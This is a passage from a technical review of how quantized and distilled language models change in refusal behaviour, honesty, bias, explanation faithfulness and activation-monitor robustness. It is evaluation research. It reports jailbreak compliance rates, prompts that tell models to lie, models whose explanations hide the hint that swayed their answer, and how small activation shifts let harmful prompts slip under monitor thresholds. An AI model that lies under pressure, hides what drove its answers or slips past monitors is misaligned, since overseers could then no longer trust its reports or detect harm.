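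Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, propose a formula with room for such a push. As Khan and Tiwari (2026) describe it in *Sirius-Tiamat*, the margin after quantization is

m′ ≈ c · m + b,

with c usually below 1 in the 16 language models tested. Shrinking a margin toward zero doesn't change its sign, so in this formula the flips come from the offset b, or from whatever error the straight line leaves out. A margin of 0.2 with c = 0.8 and b = −0.3 becomes −0.14, and a refusal turns into compliance.

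Khan and Tiwari tested the formula on Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses among named options. Rounding barely changed the scale of the margins (c stayed between 0.95 and 1.01), but the offset b went from −0.02 at 8 bits to −1.23 at 3 bits. Because they always measured the margin in favor of the original model's choice, the negative offset means that rounding weakened the preference for whatever the model had chosen, rather than favoring one particular answer. The original margins still predicted which decisions would flip. At 4 bits, a randomly chosen flipped decision had a smaller original margin than a randomly chosen unflipped one 91% of the time.

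Different quantizers may thus put similar inputs at risk even when they change the model's behavior in different directions. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods and found that their errors on web text fell largely on the same passages, with an average correlation of 0.82. In Shewale and colleagues' tests with persuasive wrong answers to math problems, however, round-to-nearest made the smaller reward models easier to fool, changing 146 decisions for the worse and 54 for the better. In a second family of models, round-to-nearest again made the models easier to fool, but NF4, another 4-bit format, made them harder to fool.

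Model size probably matters too. The share of decisions within 2σ of the boundary fell from 24.9% in a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters to 7.0% in one with 8 billion. If refusals follow the same trend, they would change less in larger chat models than in the 3–4B models Kaya tested, but nobody has run Kaya's controls on a large model.

The simple formula is also less reliable for models that generate text. For one 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B that judged pairs of replies, the formula predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did. Kaya describes a similar result from Razan and Shivam (2026), in which the weakest refusals flipped first, but random noise predicted fewer flips than real 4-bit rounding caused.

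## Measuring refusal as a detection task

When refusal is treated as a detection task, refusing a harmful request is a hit and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm. The hit rate depends both on how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones and on how willing it is to refuse. Signal detection theory gives a separate measure of each, calculated from the hit rate and the false alarm rate.

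### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory assumes that every request produces some internal signal of harm and that the model refuses when the signal exceeds a threshold. The signals for harmless requests follow a normal distribution. Those for harmful requests follow another, with the same spread but a higher average. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between them. Both follow from the two refusal rates:

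d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ · [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A model with a d′ of zero refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often. The model leans toward refusing when c is negative and toward complying when c is positive.

Suppose an original refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. Three builds of it might behave like this:

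| Version | Refuses harmful | Refuses harmless | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| More cautious build | 96% | 22% | 2.56 | −0.5 |
| More permissive build | 78% | 4% | 2.56 | +0.5 |
| Less sensitive build | 84% | 16% | 2.00 | 0 |

The cautious build gives harmful help less often but refuses twice as many harmless requests. The permissive build does the reverse. The less sensitive build makes more errors of both kinds. A test with only harmful requests would show fewer refusals from both the permissive and the less sensitive build, and the permissive build would look worse than the less sensitive one.

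Whether a model has a shifted criterion or lost sensitivity also affects how to repair it. Gupta and Tanwisuth varied the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. The average criterion was 0.30 with prompts that put refusal first and 0.55 with prompts that put answering first, and all 13 models had a lower criterion with the refusal-first prompts. The effects on d′ were smaller and less consistent. An operator might therefore correct a shifted criterion with a system prompt, but restoring lost sensitivity would probably require a different build or more training.

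If a model refuses every harmful request, z is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests. With this correction, a model that refuses 220 out of 220 requests gets a z of 2.84, and one that refuses 1,000 out of 1,000 gets 3.29, so d′ depends on the size of the test as well as on the model. A useful test therefore needs harmful requests that the original model doesn't always refuse.

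### A more cautious build of Llama

Llama-3.2-3B's 4-bit build, which complied with fewer jailbreaks than its original, also refused more of the 210 harmless requests that Kaya tested in the same style. Kaya did not calculate d′ or c. The last two columns are new calculations from Kaya's rates:

| Version | Did not comply with jailbreaks | Refused harmless requests in the same style | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
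| Original | 55.0% | 9.5% | 1.44 | 0.59 |
| 4-bit build | 65.2% | 15.2% | 1.42 | 0.32 |

For the original, z(0.550) is 0.13 and z(0.095) is −1.31, so d′ is 0.13 + 1.31 = 1.44 and c is −½ · (0.13 − 1.31) = 0.59. For the build, the z values are 0.39 and −1.03.

Sensitivity (d′) hardly changed, while the criterion fell by 0.27, about the same as the difference between the answer-first and refusal-first prompts in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study. The build became more cautious, with no sign that it got better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Kaya's counts of prompts on which the two versions differed give approximate 95% intervals of −0.39 to −0.16 for the change in the criterion and −0.25 to +0.22 for the change in d′. The fall in the criterion is fairly clear, but the test could have missed a modest change in sensitivity.

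The labels for the two kinds of prompt also differ slightly. On jailbreaks, partial compliance counted as compliance and an incoherent reply as non-compliance. On harmless requests, a partial refusal counted as a refusal. A reply that half complies is therefore an error on either kind of prompt, which lowers d′ for both versions. The comparison on harmless requests was exploratory, since Kaya had not registered it in advance, and its p-value of 0.017 is not corrected for multiple tests. It is based on the 22 requests that only one version refused, 17 by the build and 5 by the original.

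Kaya ran the same harmless requests on the other two models, along with 250 plainly worded ones from a test set called XSTest. These are the shares that each version refused:

| Model | Harmless requests | Original | 4-bit | MXFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Plain | 26.0% | 19.6% | 32.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Jailbreak style | 8.6% | 7.6% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Plain | 17.2% | 16.8% | 18.4% |
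| Llama-3.2-3B | Jailbreak style | 9.5% | 15.2% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Plain | 17.6% | 18.8% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Jailbreak style | 21.0% | 12.4% | 19.5% |

No change on plain requests was significant after correction. The largest change on jailbreak-style requests was in Qwen3-4B, whose 4-bit build refused them 8.6 points less often. That build also complied more often with the first 200 jailbreaks that Kaya tried. Together, those rates give a d′ of 1.53 for the original and 1.58 for the build, while c rises from 0.04 to 0.36, the reverse of what happened to Llama. This shift is probably overstated, because most of the increase in compliance disappeared on held-out jailbreaks.

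### Choosing the prompts

The harmless requests have to resemble the harmful ones. The Llama build had become more likely to refuse anything phrased like a jailbreak, which plain harmless requests can't reveal. If a tester paired its jailbreak results with its results on plain requests, d′ would rise from 1.07 to 1.35, and the build would seem to have become significantly better at recognizing harm.

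*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions and 200 closely matched unsafe ones. The safe questions, such as how to kill weeds or steal a car in a video game, share words with dangerous ones. The researchers made the unsafe questions by slightly editing safe ones, for example by changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". The ten types of safe question are worth reporting separately, because the 2023 version of GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4% of safe questions overall but 52% of those about fictional characters' private details. Each prompt is a single English sentence, and Röttger and colleagues describe the unsafe prompts as a check on the safe ones, not as a full safety test.

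WildJailbreak, the source of Kaya's jailbreaks, has harder cases. Its evaluation set contains harmful requests disguised with tactics that real users have tried, plus the 210 harmless requests in the same style. The harmless requests are not individually paired with the harmful ones, so a difference in topic could still affect d′.

Testing only harmful requests can miss a large change in how often a model refuses safe ones. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. The 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-0.5B refused 22.4 percentage points more of XSTest's safe prompts than the original model did, but only 1.0 point more of the plainly harmful requests in AdvBench. Quantizing Qwen2.5-1.5B had the opposite effect, lowering refusals of safe prompts by 15.2 points.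 Across all eight models, the average refusal rate on safe prompts barely changed, from 18.6% to 19.1%.

**Borderline prompts** make a test more sensitive because decisions with thin margins are the most likely to flip. Khan and Tiwari point out that the original model's margins are available before anyone tests a build. In their decision model, 4% of items from familiar tasks had a margin below one, compared with 59% of items from public test sets, and this accounted for much of the difference in flips. A tester of chat models could sample several replies from the original model to each request and keep the requests it refuses only some of the time.

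Borderline prompts should include both requests that the original model narrowly refused and requests that it narrowly answered. If the tester keeps only the refused ones, the quantized or distilled model can only lose refusals, and random changes will look like a loss of safety. A set of borderline prompts also exaggerates how often users would notice a change, so the test needs a separate sample of typical requests.

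**Categories of harm** need separate results, since a build could refuse fewer requests about weapons and more about insults. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) used 300 requests across ten topics, including weapons, fraud and self-harm, at five levels of harm. The layout is good, but 30 requests per topic are too few to measure a small shift in any one topic, because a single reply moves the topic's rate by 3.3 points. Adding paraphrases doesn't solve this, since a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the others. For SORRY-Bench, which has several wordings of each question, Kaya treated all versions of a question as one unit when calculating intervals.

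**Languages** need separate results too. A test in English gives no direct evidence about refusals in Hindi or Swahili, and a quantizer calibrated mostly on English text may preserve other languages less well. Translating the same matched pairs keeps the comparison fair, but a fluent speaker should check that translation hasn't made an innocent phrase threatening, or the reverse.

Held-out prompts protect against chance findings, as the shrinking effect in Qwen3-4B shows. The tester can explore freely on one set of prompts, then settle on a comparison and run it once on the held-out set. Some of the held-out prompts should be new, because XSTest has been public since 2023 and developers may have trained their models on it.

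### Objections to the two numbers

A hit rate and a false-alarm rate give one point on an ROC curve. Using the formula for d′ to infer the rest of the curve requires assuming that both distributions are normal with equal spread. If the spreads differ, changing the threshold alone will change the calculated d′.

Data from Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, show how large this effect can be. They took published results for a version of Llama 3 8B with an adjustable refusal threshold and read off both rates at twelve settings. For the model whose training data included harmless lookalikes, the formula gives a d′ of 1.7 at the most cautious setting, where the model refused 97.8% of the requests it should refuse and 62.0% of the others. At a middle setting, where those rates were 93.4% and 9.3%, d′ is 2.8, although only the threshold had changed.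 The error is smaller over a range like the one in Kaya's Llama results. Between the settings with false-alarm rates of 9.3% and 15.2%, d′ differs by 0.15. A difference of that size between a build and its original is therefore weak evidence that sensitivity has changed.

The remedy is to measure more points. A tester can run both models under several system prompts, or sample ten replies to each request and use the number of refusals as a rating from 0 to 10, like a radiologist's confidence rating. Calculating the area under the resulting curve doesn't require assuming normal distributions. Gupta and Tanwisuth calculated their curves from the equal-variance formula, so those curves don't serve this purpose.

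d′ also depends on how hard the prompts are. Gupta and Tanwisuth's estimates changed when they restricted the test to fewer requests. This problem affects comparisons of d′ across studies, but comparing a build with its original on identical prompts largely avoids it.

The criterion can change without a change in caution. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* explains, the criterion reflects every response bias, including a preference for one answer word. Abbas and colleagues found such a bias in a yes-or-no reading test. After 4-bit quantization, SmolLM2-135M's share of "Yes" answers fell from 58% to 19%, though the model barely distinguished right from wrong answers before or after. Similarly, a build that has become more likely to open its replies with "I" might refuse more often without being more sensitive to risk.

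Neither number accounts for how bad each kind of error is. Suppose one in ten jailbreak-style requests is harmful. Per 1,000 such requests, the 4-bit Llama build would give about 10 fewer harmful answers than the original and wrongly refuse about 51 more harmless requests. It would be an improvement only if a harmful answer were at least five times as bad as a wrongful refusal. That is easy to accept for requests about explosives but not for rude jokes, which is another reason to report categories separately.

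### Caution and discrimination in distilled models

Du and colleagues separate the same two properties in a mathematical model of distillation. One parameter, A, is the overall tendency to refuse. The other, K, is the ability to discriminate between hazardous and ordinary requests:

K = logit(hit rate) − logit(false-alarm rate),

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). This is d′ with a logistic curve in place of the normal one. For Kaya's Llama, K goes from 2.45 to 2.35, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which curve we choose. Across the twelve thresholds, K averaged 4.5 in the model trained with harmless lookalikes and 3.5 in the one trained without them. Teaching a model with such contrasts therefore seems to improve its discrimination rather than just its willingness to answer.

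In this theory, a student inherits both properties from its teacher. The difference between the teacher's influence on ordinary and on hazardous requests changes the student's K, and the sum of the two influences changes its A. A student can inherit a teacher's excessive caution without its ability to tell hazardous requests from ordinary ones. The theory also predicts that discrimination can disappear over repeated rounds of distillation if each student is much smaller than its teacher. Du and colleagues collected their data by changing the threshold of models that were already trained, and didn't test these predictions on distilled models.

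At least one experiment doesn't fit Du and colleagues' theory. In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on 6,000 WildJailbreak prompts, half of them harmful. The 8-billion-parameter teacher refused only 17.5% of the harmless prompts, so under the theory its influence should have made the student more likely to answer them. Instead, with a training objective that compares whole replies, the student came to refuse nearly all of both the harmless and the harmful prompts. Refusals are short and formulaic, so the student's refusals match the teacher's more easily than long, varied answers do, and the objective rewards those matches. Objectives that compare the models token by token moved both refusal rates toward the teacher's. The theory has no term for the training objective, which in this case determined whether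 the student still treated harmful and harmless prompts differently.

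## Honesty and bias in quantized models

A quantized model can refuse exactly the same requests as the original model and still produce more false statements or stereotypes. Tests of honesty and bias are harder to interpret than refusal tests because the result often depends on whether the model picks an answer from a list or writes its own.

### Knowing a fact, stating it and lying about it

A single truthfulness score combines three kinds of failure. The model may not have learned the fact, it may have learned the fact but mishandle the question's format, or it may contradict what it learned because the prompt favors a false answer.

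Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separate knowledge from honesty by asking about each fact in two ways. Neutral questions establish the model's belief, meaning the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt favors a falsehood. A pressure prompt then creates a situation where a false statement would be useful, for instance in a press statement. A statement that contradicts the model's belief counts as a lie, while a false belief counts as inaccuracy.

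Ren and colleagues argue that many supposed honesty benchmarks mostly measure accuracy. Among the models they tested in early 2025, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

This design would suit a comparison between a build and its original if the tester used only facts about which the two models hold the same belief. The benchmark doesn't count a lie when the model has no consistent belief, so a build that has forgotten facts can look more honest. Suppose the original has a belief about 900 of 1,000 facts and lies about 270 of them, while the build has a belief about 700 and lies about 224. The lie rate falls from 27.0% to 22.4%, but the share of beliefs that the model contradicts rises from 30% to 32%.

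### True-or-false statements and TruthfulQA

For their true-or-false test, Fu and colleagues used seven chat models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and statements on six topics, such as cities and Spanish words. Some statements were plain, some contained "not", and others joined two claims with "and" or "or". The 4-bit builds used AWQ or GPTQ, and the 2-bit builds used versions of AQLM, the codebook method. These are the shares of correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B:

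| Version | Plain | With "not" | With "and" | With "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.2% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 55.9% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 95.1% | 91.8% | 90.4% | 54.6% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 96.8% | 93.4% | 94.9% | 59.4% |
| AQLM, 2-bit, one codebook | 85.1% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 48.8% |
| AQLM, 2-bit, two codebooks | 68.5% | 49.4% | 81.1% | 63.5% |

Rounding to 4 bits did little harm here, while the two-codebook build lost almost 29 points on plain statements. (The paper's text attributes this drop to the other 2-bit build, but its results table shows it for the two-codebook build.) The two-codebook build did no better than chance on statements with "not", yet it judged 81.1% of the "and" statements correctly, which would be unlikely if it had lost the facts. Much of the problem therefore seems to be in expressing facts it still stores. The "or" results are little evidence either way, because the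 original model was already close to chance.

The results for other models are less consistent. The AWQ build of Qwen2.5-14B fell from 92% to 74% on "and" statements, while the GPTQ build stayed at 93%. Larger models declined less at 2 bits, and Llama-3.1-70B lost less than one percentage point on plain statements.

TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Fu and colleagues used it both as a multiple-choice test and as an open one, in which GPT-4o judged whether each reply was truthful and whether it was informative. For Llama-3.1-8B the two forms disagree:

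| Version | Best option chosen | Truthful replies | Informative replies | Truthful × informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.6% | 60.1% | 27.5% | 16.5% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 36.5% | 59.6% | 23.3% | 13.9% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 36.3% | 59.2% | 23.7% | 14.1% |
| AQLM, 2-bit, one codebook | 31.9% | 59.7% | 44.2% | 26.4% |
| AQLM, 2-bit, two codebooks | 30.6% | 56.2% | 29.1% | 16.4% |

The one-codebook 2-bit build scores clearly worse than the original on multiple choice but much better on the combined score for open replies. The open prompt told models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain, and that reply counts as truthful but uninformative. The 2-bit build presumably used it less often. The combined score is also the product of the truthful and informative rates, so it equals the share of replies that are both only if the two properties are independent.

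Fu and colleagues recommend DoLa, which chooses tokens by contrasting the predictions of different layers, to offset the damage from quantization. With DoLa, the AWQ build's combined score rose to 17.5%, slightly above the original model's score without DoLa. But DoLa also raised the original's score to 24.1%, so the gap between the two grew from 2.6 points to 6.5.

### Instructions to lie

In Fu and colleagues' study, blunt prompts turned quantized models' correct answers into false ones. One of the six prompts told the model that it was a dishonest assistant that always lies.

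According to the paper, prompts instructing models to lie led them to give untruthful answers at full precision, 4 bits and 2 bits. The paper does not estimate whether quantized models obeyed these prompts more often than the originals, and it leaves quantization's effect on this susceptibility to later research. The result is therefore evidence about chat models in general, but only weak evidence about the effect of quantization.

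The study's probe results support the same interpretation. In the upper layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, even on topics the probes weren't trained on. This held for both the original model and the AWQ build, under both honest and lying prompts.

To isolate the effect of quantization, a tester could measure how much a prompt that tells the model to lie raises the rate of false answers in each model, and compare the increases. If the original goes from 3% false answers to 60% and the quantized model from 5% to 62%, both rates have risen by 57 points, so quantization hasn't made the model more susceptible to the prompt. A smaller increase in the quantized model wouldn't necessarily mean it is more honest, since a damaged model may follow instructions less well. Pressure prompts like those of Ren and colleagues reduce this problem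 because they give the model a motive to make a false statement and avoid obvious role-play.

### Stereotypes in open answers

Bias tests raise the same question about form. *QuantiBias* compares closed and open tests on builds of Qwen3.6-27B. The closed test is BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. In its ambiguous questions, a man and a woman might attend an engineering event, and the model has to say which of them is the engineer. The text doesn't say, so the correct answer is "unknown". The open test consists of requests in eight languages that leave room for a stereotype but don't require one. Two models judged the open answers separately:

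| Measure | 16-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit | 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful requests | 97.9% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| Correct on ambiguous BBQ questions | 97.2% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| Stereotype in open answer (Claude Sonnet 5 judging) | not run | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Stereotype in open answer (Qwen3-8B judging) | not run | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.8% |

Claude labeled about a quarter of the open answers as containing a stereotype, a problem that testing only refusals and BBQ would have missed. In one case, the 1-bit build wrote in Japanese that a careless appearance implies a lack of responsibility, while the 4-bit build declined to endorse the idea. The paper lists eight such cases, but it selected only those where the 1-bit build did worse, so they can't show an overall trend.

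The table has no open-answer result for the 16-bit original, which may produce stereotypes just as often. If it does, the rate of one quarter is due to Qwen3.6-27B itself, not its compression. *QuantiBias* treats the rise with compression as provisional, because the rate climbs steadily when Qwen3-8B judges the answers but is roughly flat when Claude does. In a comparison of five other model families, no change between 8 and 2 bits was large enough to distinguish from chance.

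Some better evidence suggests that going from 4 bits to 2 can make open answers more biased. On CEB, a separate open-ended bias test, the rate of biased continuations rose between the 4-bit and 2-bit builds from 13.5% to 23.0% by Claude's labels and from 3.5% to 21.9% by Qwen3-8B's. On the main test, the rate for Gemma-4-31B rose from 27.6% to 31.7% by Claude's labels. These results don't show whether going from 16 bits to 4 also increases bias.

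The results can also depend on whether the model reasons before it answers. When Qwen3-8B labeled the answers, turning reasoning on cut the 1-bit Qwen build's rate of stereotyped answers from 7.8% to 3.0%. The 4-bit Gemma build gave 18 stereotyped answers out of 480 both with and without reasoning.

### The "unknown" option

Closed tests can mislead in another way, because a model can lower its bias score just by answering "unknown" more often. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, ran three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters at five precisions on 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions. Each model answered every question five times with a single letter, for a total of 911,100 records. The last row here is a new calculation, the share left over for the person who doesn't fit the stereotype:

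| Answer | 16-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" (correct) | 76.4% | 63.1% |
| Stereotyped person | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Other person | 6.1% | 12.7% |

On average, the 3-bit builds guessed more often, and the additional guesses favored neither person. The share of stereotyped answers rose by 6.7 points and the share of opposite answers by 6.6. These averages don't fit Rath and Maliakkal's conclusion that quantization makes models fall back on stereotypes from their early training. Guessing more often is a different fault from stronger prejudice, but it is still a fault, because a guess about who committed a crime can harm whichever person it names.

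The study also tracked individual questions. Of those that a 16-bit model never answered with the stereotype in five tries, between 6.0% and 21.1% got at least one stereotyped answer at 3 bits, depending on the model, and 2.2% to 5.6% did at 4 bits. Some of this would happen by chance even if the model had not changed. If a question has a 5% chance of a stereotyped answer, five tries will all avoid it 77% of the time, and the next five will then include at least one 23% of the time. But the 8-bit builds changed on only 0.1% to 0.9% of the questions, so chance explains little of the change at 3 bits. Conversely, questions that had usually received the stereotyped answer did so less often at 3 bits, about 71% of the time instead of 96%.

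The abstract says that perplexity rose by less than 3% at 4 bits in all three models, but the paper's table gives rises of 2.8% to 10.5%. At 3 bits the rises were 10% to 83%, so a perplexity check would have given some warning where the damage was greatest.

Quantization can also make a model say "unknown" too often. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker, 2026) included BBQ questions whose text gives the answer, so "unknown" is wrong. Of 50 quantized builds, 26 gave fewer biased answers than their originals, but 20 of those 26 also said "unknown" more often when the text contained the answer. In the most extreme case, an 8-bit build of SmolLM2-1.7B, biased answers fell by 15.1 points and wrong "unknown" answers rose by 16.0 points, while accuracy barely changed, from 43.3% to 42.9%.

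Paxton and colleagues then took questions that models had answered with "unknown" and removed that option, so the models had to pick a person. The choices revealed preferences that the "unknown" answers had hidden. The pattern of these preferences across social categories was nearly the same before and after 4-bit quantization, with correlations of at least 0.975. The preferences were therefore already present in the original models, and quantization mainly changed how often they appeared in the models' answers.

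The wording of the instructions also affected the results. Only 14 of the 50 builds shifted in the same direction under all five versions of the prompt, though chance alone would produce only about three. For most builds, a test with a single wording could therefore show either an improvement or a decline, depending on which wording was used.

### Changes that cancel out between groups

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) report in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* that up to 21% of answers flipped between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score showed no significant change. This is churn, measured on bias instead of accuracy. They tested 50 builds on questions from nine closed and four open datasets. The paper is another version of the study by Hua and colleagues that linked uncertainty to changed answers.

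The 21% comes from an open-ended dataset of five-turn conversations. On two closed-question datasets, one of them BBQ, the figure was 13% to 14%. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labeled the open-ended answers, and a student checked samples from three of the four open-ended datasets by hand. On two of those three, only about half of the flips the classifier flagged were real. The student did not check the dataset with the 21%, so that figure is less reliable than the closed-question ones, which don't depend on a classifier.

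Overall bias scores can also combine a drop in bias for one social group with a rise for another. Across the quantized versions of Qwen2.5-14B, biased answers on BBQ fell by 10.3 points for questions about short people and rose by 7 points for questions about men. The paper also reports a wider range, from −14.1 to +18.6 points, but these are the largest swings among many groups and quantized versions, and they come from different models.

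### Matching the test to the product

The same multiple-choice questions can give different results depending on how the tester determines the model's answer. Hua and colleagues calculated the average probability of the words in each option and took the option with the highest average as the model's answer. With this method, the "unknown" option on BBQ had a probability near zero. In Rath and Maliakkal's test, where models wrote a letter, "unknown" was the most common answer. Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B.

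*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tests the same models for bias in both the probabilities they assign to sentences and the answers they write. RedditBias compares the probabilities of a stereotyped sentence and its opposite, and a score of 50 means no preference. Rounding Llama-3.1-8B to 3 bits with AWQ moved its RedditBias score from 73.4 to 66.7, an apparent improvement, but its bias score on ambiguous BBQ questions, which it answered in text, rose from 3.8 to 13.0. Noise in the probabilities could explain the apparent improvement, because a model that preferred sentences at random would score 50. With AWQ at 4 bits, the RedditBias score hardly changed, but the BBQ score still rose to 7.0.

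A tester should therefore use the same form of output as the product. For a chat assistant, that means written replies, with the product's system prompt, languages and reasoning setting. If a program acts on a single letter from the model, a multiple-choice test is right, and it should offer "unknown" only if the product does. The original model has to answer in the same form.

The main argument for closed questions is that a program can score them without error. In *QuantiBias*, the choice of judge changed the stereotype rate by a factor of three to six, far more than the choice of build did. Closed questions can also help find the cause of a change. If a build's written replies become more biased, testing it with and without the "unknown" option can show whether its preferences changed or it only began to guess more. For honesty, the tester can have both models write the press statement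 and then use neutral questions to check whether a false claim in it is a lie or a mistake.

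## Explanations, activation monitors and tool use after quantization

A judge can label refusals, false statements and stereotypes in a model's replies. Oversight also relies on the model's explanations of its answers, classifiers run on its internal activations, and limits on the software tools it may use. Quantization could make any of these less reliable even if the replies look the same.

### Explanations of a model's own answers

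An explanation is faithful if it identifies what determined the answer. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) compared explanations from six Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, before and after quantization. They quantized the models with GPTQ and the bitsandbytes library, each at 4 and 8 bits, and with AWQ at 4 bits.

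Their main test puts a misleading hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and asks the model to think step by step. If the hint changes the answer but the explanation doesn't mention the hint, the explanation counts as unfaithful. For example, a model might switch from A to B because the user suggested B, then argue for B without mentioning the suggestion.

The tasks were to decide whether one sentence follows from another, to check health claims and to answer commonsense questions. These are the shares of explanations whose label changed after quantization:

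| Method | Faithful to unfaithful | Unfaithful to faithful | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 16.9% | 5.1% | −11.8 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 7.1% | 4.9% | −2.2 |
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | 8.2% | 6.4% | −1.8 |
| bitsandbytes, 8-bit | 5.6% | 3.7% | −1.9 |
| GPTQ, 8-bit (Qwen models only) | 4.6% | 3.4% | −1.2 |

Most of the GPTQ loss at 4 bits comes from Qwen's own 4-bit GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-14B. Its rate of faithful explanations fell from 90.0% to 41.8% on the sentence task, from 94.3% to 49.4% on health claims and from 88.8% to 30.6% on commonsense questions. The average drop for the other five models, calculated from the published rates, was only 2.6 points.

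The usual checks would have missed this failure. The build's accuracy on the sentence task rose from 69.5% to 78.5%, and automatic scores for the quality of its explanations barely changed. CC-SHAP, another measure of faithfulness, estimates how much each part of the prompt contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns on a scale from −1 to 1. Its score on the sentence task rose from 0.82 to 0.90, wrongly suggesting that the explanations had become more faithful.

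It isn't clear what went wrong in this build. The faithful share falls if hints sway the model more often or if the model mentions them less often, and the study reports only the combined result. A supervisor would want to know which happened, because a model that is easily swayed but mentions the hints is less of a problem than one that is swayed without mentioning them.

Here too, the number of bits is a poor predictor of how much a model loses. The 8-bit bitsandbytes build of Llama3-70B lost about 9 to 11 points on each task, while the 4-bit AWQ build of the same model lost nothing.

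Wang and colleagues also asked the models for counterfactuals, which are small edits to the input that should change the answer. They then gave each edited input back to the model to see whether its answer changed as intended. The counterfactuals' faithfulness fell by 1.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for the step-by-step explanations.

In a separate study, 48 participants generally rated explanations from the original models as more coherent and trustworthy. These ratings don't show whether a hint changed the answer, since a reader can't tell that from the explanation alone. Three language models rated the same explanations, but none agreed with the participants to a statistically significant degree, so they couldn't replace the human raters.

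### Activation monitors trained before quantization

An activation monitor is a probe, like those of Fu and colleagues, that flags problems such as harmful requests. To train one, a developer runs labeled prompts through the original model and records the activations h at one layer. Logistic regression then finds a list of weights w and a constant b so that the score

s = w · h + b

is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. After training, w and b stay fixed.

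If the developer later quantizes the model, the same prompt produces slightly different activations h′, and the score changes by w · (h′ − h). Only the part of the change along w affects the monitor, however large the change is in other directions. Even a small change along w can push a harmful prompt's score below the alarm threshold.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained four monitors on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and tested them after twelve kinds of update. Three of the monitors detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and the fourth distinguished XSTest's unsafe questions from their safe lookalikes. Duan trained each monitor at six layers, with five different samples of the training data. Three of the quantized formats were available only for Qwen, which left 2,520 of the 2,880 possible combinations, or cells.

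Five of the updates were forms of quantization. The other seven involved further training with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. The developer can keep those weights separate or merge them into the model, and QLoRA trains them on top of a 4-bit model. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 in AUC as a large drop and an AUC below 0.70 as a failure:

| Update | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Failures |
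|---|---|---|---|
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit and 8-bit | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization did much less damage than further training. Duan suggests this is because quantization is designed to preserve what the model computes, whereas training can freely change its internal representations. The study didn't test this explanation.

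The 840 quantized cells are weaker evidence that quantization is safe for monitors than they appear to be, because they come from only seven builds, two of Gemma and five of Qwen, and cells from the same build are likely to succeed or fail together. Seven builds without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate per build of up to about 35%.

The frequency of large drops also depended on the type of monitor. Across all twelve updates, 57.1% of the cells for personal information had a large drop, compared with 7.9% of those for XSTest. Two of the three LoRA training sets dealt with safety and personal information, so part of this difference may come from the choice of updates.

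After further training, the activations usually still contained the information a monitor needs, but in a different form. When Duan trained new monitors on the updated models in 42 cells, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Another repair, which needs no labels, runs the same prompts through the original and updated models and learns a mapping from the new activations back to the old ones. In a further test, it recovered at least half of the lost AUC in all 111 damaged cells.

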